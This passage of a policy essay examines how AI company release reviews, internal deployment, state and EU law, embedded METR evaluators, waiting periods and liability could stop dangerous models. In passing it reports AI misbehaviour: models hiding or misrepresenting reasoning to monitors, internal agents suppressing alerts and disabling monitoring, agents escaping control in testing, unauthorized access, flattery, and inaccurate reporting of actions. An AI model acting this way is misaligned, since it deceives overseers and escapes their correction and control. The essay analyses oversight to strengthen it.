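Keeping a model internal reduces some dangers more than others. It prevents most attackers from using the model, at least until someone steals it, but it does much less to reduce harm from the model's own unauthorized actions. Suppose customers would have given the model 100 million tasks a month and employees give it 1 million, with the same small chance of a dangerous action on each task. Internal use then causes 1% as many incidents as customer use would have. But if each internal incident does 100 times as much damage, because employees' agents can reach the company's training code and security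 systems, the expected harm is the same.

A company that uses a model only internally also has no outside users to notice its problems. Users noticed within days that GPT-4o had become absurdly flattering. If only a few hundred employees had used it, and had come to rely on it for advice about their own research, the flattery might have lasted much longer.

An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models as well as releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is consistent with this. It considers models that act against people's intentions, either in ways Anthropic knows about or only in particular situations, and treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use than from internal use.

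Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally and monitors how employees use them. Some checks use software to read records of what the models did, while others can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and it also covers an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic has no plan to sell it.

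Model 2 is less hidden than the secret projects at Neptune, because the public knows it exists and can read a risk assessment. Its case is also weak evidence that reviews push companies to keep models internal. A company may keep a model internal because it seems dangerous, because it costs too much to run for customers, or because a better one is nearly ready. We would need a record of the decision to know which reason mattered.

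An unreleased model can still be valuable to the company that built it. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. A pharmaceutical company gains little from a drug it can't sell, so a refusal usually ends the project. But an AI company whose model fails a release review can still use it to do research around the clock, and has a strong reason to do so.

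Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people and software checking them. If this is right, monitoring is less dependable, and internal use is harder to accept. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Slower releases can also mean longer internal use, so their benefit depends on what employees are allowed to do with a model before it is released.

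### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they review safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

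Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. They give the state some view of models the public never sees but no power to block them, and three months is a long time in AI development. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an agent that wrecked one small company's database would fall far below the threshold.

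The European Union's AI Act generally applies once a company makes a model available in the EU. Its preamble says the obligations for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice commit to assessing and reducing serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

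The code therefore covers a model intended for European customers before its launch, but it may not cover one that a company intends to keep for its own research, even if that model is more powerful. Such rules could encourage companies to keep models internal, but the extra paperwork for a release costs little compared with the revenue, so it is unlikely to deter them from releasing a model.

### Partners, published weights and people who leave

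Risky work can also move to another organization. Microsoft, a partner in the joint safety board, tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's decision. This shows that a partner can avoid a review, but it provides little evidence about the effect of strictness, because the board had not refused. A stricter board might have taken longer and given Microsoft more reason to skip the review, or it might have had enough authority to prevent the test.

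Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to weaken its safeguards. A strict review at one company could send users to such models even if no project moves. Suppose a company's safeguards turn away 1,000 attackers and 400 of them switch to a freely available model that works equally well. The safeguards have then stopped 600 attackers, although the company would count 1,000. To find the real number, researchers would need to track the people who were refused, which would be difficult because those people have good reasons to avoid it.

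The clearest example of a review sending AI work elsewhere is Character.AI. In 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had repeatedly declined to give the public access to a chatbot that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had developed there. At least once, executives said it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two researchers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in 2022. In 2024, a Florida mother sued the startup, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

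Google's caution kept one chatbot off the market for a while and helped create a startup with less to lose. If Google had released the chatbot, it might have set more careful restrictions, or it might have put a similar product in front of far more teenagers. In August 2024, Google licensed the startup's technology and rehired both founders.

Drug development gives a reason to expect trouble when someone leaves over a rejected project and founds a company to pursue it. In Guedj and Scharfstein's study of cancer drugs, young companies with plenty of cash moved far more of their drugs into the next trial, and almost none of those drugs went further. A founder who has just left over a project's rejection is also unlikely to reject it at the new company.

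However, many of the people who have publicly explained their departures left because they thought their employers were too lax. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI after it dissolved her safety team. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. When such people leave, the company keeps its risky projects and loses some of the employees most likely to object to them.

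## Which changes to a review would make it stop more dangerous systems?

To stop more dangerous systems, a company can change what its reviewers ask, who reviews, and when. Outsiders can also make the consequences of a failed review more serious for the company. Hardly anyone has tested these changes at AI companies, so the case for most of them rests on how they work and on experience elsewhere.

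### A condition that sales can't outweigh

The simplest change is to make safety a condition for passing instead of one score among several. In the earlier hypothetical where users like the fault, managers approve 16 of 20 dangerous projects and 40 of 80 sound ones, so 28.6% of approved projects are dangerous. Suppose every approved project must then pass a safety test that stops three-quarters of the dangerous ones and a tenth of the sound ones. The company loses four sound products, but only four of the 40 projects that pass are dangerous, so the dangerous share falls to 10%.

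OpenAI did something like this in September 2026 when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* indicates that the concerns were whether the model did only what users had authorized and accurately reported what it had done. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

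A condition lowers the share of dangerous projects only if its test stops them more often than sound ones. If the test stopped both equally often, the dangerous share would stay at 28.6%. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Teams have more reason to train this way when they can't launch without a pass. Baronchelli also noted that tests of a single agent can't always predict how a group of agents will behave. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train for the test, but it doesn't help predict group behavior.

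### A stopping rule written in advance

Managers who have just seen a bad result can usually find a reason to discount it. With a stopping rule, they decide before the test which results will halt the project. Stock exchanges use such a rule when they suspend trading after prices move by a preset amount. In experiments by Boulding and colleagues, a rule chosen by someone else worked better than one the executives had set for themselves.

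Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a version for AI developers. A company would publish how long it took to build each new model and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. It would also publish what must be finished before the next major step, such as certain tests or investigations of recent incidents. Comparing the two times shows whether reviewers are falling behind, though not whether the models are safe. If a company finishes a model every three months and its only review team needs four months for each, then after two years the company will have built eight models and the team will have reviewed five.

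A numerical rule still leaves room for argument. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was worded less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A doubling appears to be close to the level at which Anthropic's rules call for an early warning. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the warning threshold.

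Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous risk report. There can be good reasons to do this, but a company that both measures its progress and sets the threshold can avoid crossing it by changing either the measurement or the threshold.

A strict rule will sometimes stop a harmless system, and it can't cover a danger nobody foresaw. For example, OpenAI had no launch rule about flattery in April 2025. So reviewers also need the power to stop a project for a reason that isn't in the rule.

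### A reviewer who didn't sponsor the project

A company can give the final decision to someone who didn't back the project. In experiments, this reduced the tendency to keep investing in a failing project (escalation of commitment) but didn't end it, so the new reviewer probably also needs evidence that doesn't come from the project's backers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a challenger whose pay and promotion don't depend on approval, and who objects before the decision is made. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. They also cite Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it.

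Another of their examples is the devil's advocate, an official whom the Catholic Church paid for four centuries to argue against candidates for sainthood. John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983 and went on to canonize more saints than his predecessors from the previous five centuries combined. This is weak evidence that the devil's advocate had been holding numbers down, since a pope who wanted more saints might have both weakened the office and approved more candidates.

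The main drawback of using reviewers from outside the project is that they know less about the system. If they rely on the project team to explain it, they may repeat the team's view. And they still work for a company that needs the revenue.

### Reviews before training and internal use

In the earlier example of a model that costs $500 million to train, canceling the finished model would cost the company $180 million. If managers foresaw the low revenue, they could save $320 million by canceling before training. Canceling after an early review therefore requires a much smaller sacrifice.

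Reviewers can't test a model before it is trained, but they can check whether the company has fixed the faults in its last model, whether monitoring covers the new training run, and whether the weights will be safe from theft. Before anyone has grown attached to the results, they can also agree on rules for stopping the run. Anthropic postponed its next training run based on this kind of judgment.

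A review before internal deployment can examine a finished model and catch internal work that a release review would come too late to stop. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. He would also let the government block either step, a power that California's rules on internal use don't give it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power, though he expects disputes over judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

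Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let outsiders assess the risks from agents they used internally, in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot did not determine whether the companies could use those agents, so it doesn't show that companies would let outsiders make that decision.

More reviews also mean less time for each. A developer may start many training runs and change its models every few weeks. If every run needs a full review, reviewers will hurry, but if only major new models need one, teams have a reason to describe their work as an update.

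### A named person for each approval

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that one identifiable person own every consequential decision, including the choice of training environments and the classification of incidents. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be undone, and it would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the decision owner but not the objectors, so that junior employees could object without being punished for it. With such a record, Murati would not have had to compare two executives' accounts to find out whether a model needed a safety review.

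They also propose a test for any company that says somebody can stop its systems. The company must name the person, give the date the arrangement took effect, provide a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that it has used or has tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop can still pass if it says so. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative measure. A count of stops is harder to interpret, because frequent stops can mean either alert reviewers or careless work earlier on.

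OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts as a stop the company has used. OpenAI also promised Delaware that its safety committee would have a separate power to halt releases, but it would take a real case or an observed rehearsal to show that this power works. In a rehearsal, an observer could tell the committee about an invented fault on an ordinary workday and time how long staff needed to take a test copy of the model offline.

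AI agents would also be listed in a register, each with a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organizations had found agents running that nobody had approved. They consider the figure rough because the survey was for a company that sells control tools. Still, a register could make some hidden projects visible again.

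The evidence for named owners is indirect. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from referees to product recalls, but acknowledge that neither these mechanisms nor the theories they draw on prove that the measures will work. Three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Naming someone could even backfire. In the truck valve experiment, people who were responsible for the launch were, if anything, more likely to keep the failing product. The person who approved a model therefore probably shouldn't decide whether to withdraw it. Personal exposure can also make people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. To avoid this, Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by whether it was reasonable on the evidence available, not by how it turned out.

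### Outside evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

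The review METR had already agreed to write under the older terms shows what outsiders can establish without that access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

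Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The reason for agreeing that a model is safe matters more than the agreement. If the model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, the verdict doesn't apply to a stronger model. A commercial review that recorded only "risk: low" would leave out that reason.

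METR learned much more in a later assessment, when it had more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They could compare the private report with the public one, which is how the figure of 1.97 came out. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

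Preparing for an outside check can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for unauthorized access by its models found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

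Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. It took no payment from Anthropic for the later assessment, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves the others.

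Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank can't stop its supervisor's pay, and that the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product. They propose paying evaluators from a fund shared by the developers and letting them halt a short list of actions, such as very large training runs. Even that might not be enough, since the Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

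### A waiting period before a new model helps build the next

Amodei also proposes a speed limit: after training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. This is meant to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can check them. Lotz reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on each model that "advances the frontier".

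The longer period fits how long it took to investigate problems in three known cases, all well over 14 days. One tester needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, OpenAI needed about as long to understand its agents' unauthorized traffic, and METR's assessment took eleven weeks.

The wait delays research by less than its full length, because staff can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the work staff do during a 60-day wait would have taken 50 days with the new model, so the company loses ten days. These losses add up over several generations of models.

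Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long in total the waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
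|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Both estimates come from models by the same group, the AI Futures Project, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. By comparison, he estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

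Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog. That seems a fair judgment of the trial's direct effect. But the trial may show whether a company can keep a new model away from the researchers who most want to use it. The trial could fail if the company improves its models in many small steps and decides that none of them advances the frontier.

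### Making danger cost money

Liability changes the figures that managers already look at. In the earlier example, monitoring cost $8 million a year. If a serious incident would cost the company $100 million, monitoring pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of an incident by at least eight percentage points. If courts raise the cost to $400 million, a cut of two points is enough, so a purely commercial review would approve monitoring more readily.

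California is trying to impose such a cost. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up any profits from risky practices. He also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security.

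OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. If other laboratories have the same problem, there is less reason to treat OpenAI as unusually careless, but more reason to make such incidents expensive for every laboratory.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from keeping good records. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. According to Boone, the complaint also uses OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that writing less down is safer,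 which would undermine the decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

Mandatory reporting could reduce this problem, because a company that stays silent would be breaking the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the requirement's effectiveness depends on how regulators define a serious incident.

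Whistleblower protection helps when a company breaks such a rule. California's SB 53 bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers, if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer in another role who discovers a skipped review may have less protection. A legal remedy also comes after the employee has lost the job, and someone who wins in court may still struggle to find work in a small industry.

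Insurance could put a price on a model's danger before launch. If an insurer expected a 1% yearly chance of a $400 million loss from one model and a 3% chance of the same loss from another, it would charge at least $4 million and $12 million a year, and each model's business case would include its premium. But insurers have few past losses to learn from, and they may exclude catastrophes because they couldn't pay for them. A company with cheap, generous cover also has less reason to be careful.

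Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing that it followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and argues that liability isn't enough on its own. They are probably right, because a court can't collect a trillion dollars in damages from a company worth much less.

### Careless rivals, antitrust law and checklists

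A careful company may lose business to a careless one. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace on a single day in September 2026. Others, including David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, answered that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement.

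The objection is strong against a long pause but weak against most of the other changes. Naming the person who approved a model takes almost no time and gives rivals no information about how the model works. A reviewer from another department delays a launch by days at most if the system is sound. Amodei also thinks good practices spread through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that candidates may exaggerate such reasons to seem a good fit.

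Companies could agree to hold back models together so that none is undercut, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. That rule could apply even if the agreement's purpose were safety. This is a problem for one of Rosenbacke and colleagues' ideas, that binding stops should take effect once a set number of developers have signed up. A law that applied to every developer would avoid both the undercutting and the antitrust problem, though it would still not bind companies in other countries.

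Checklists pose a different risk, because people can complete them without thinking. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect every laboratory to support their questions, but they also expect that much of the published material will be fluent and impossible to check, and that investors will conclude the problem is under control. A form can also lead reviewers to neglect concerns that don't fit it. Before the GPT-4o update, the testers who thought the model felt slightly off had noticed more than any of the scores showed. A useful checklist would include a place for doubts that nobody can yet measure, and require whoever approves the launch to answer them in writing first.
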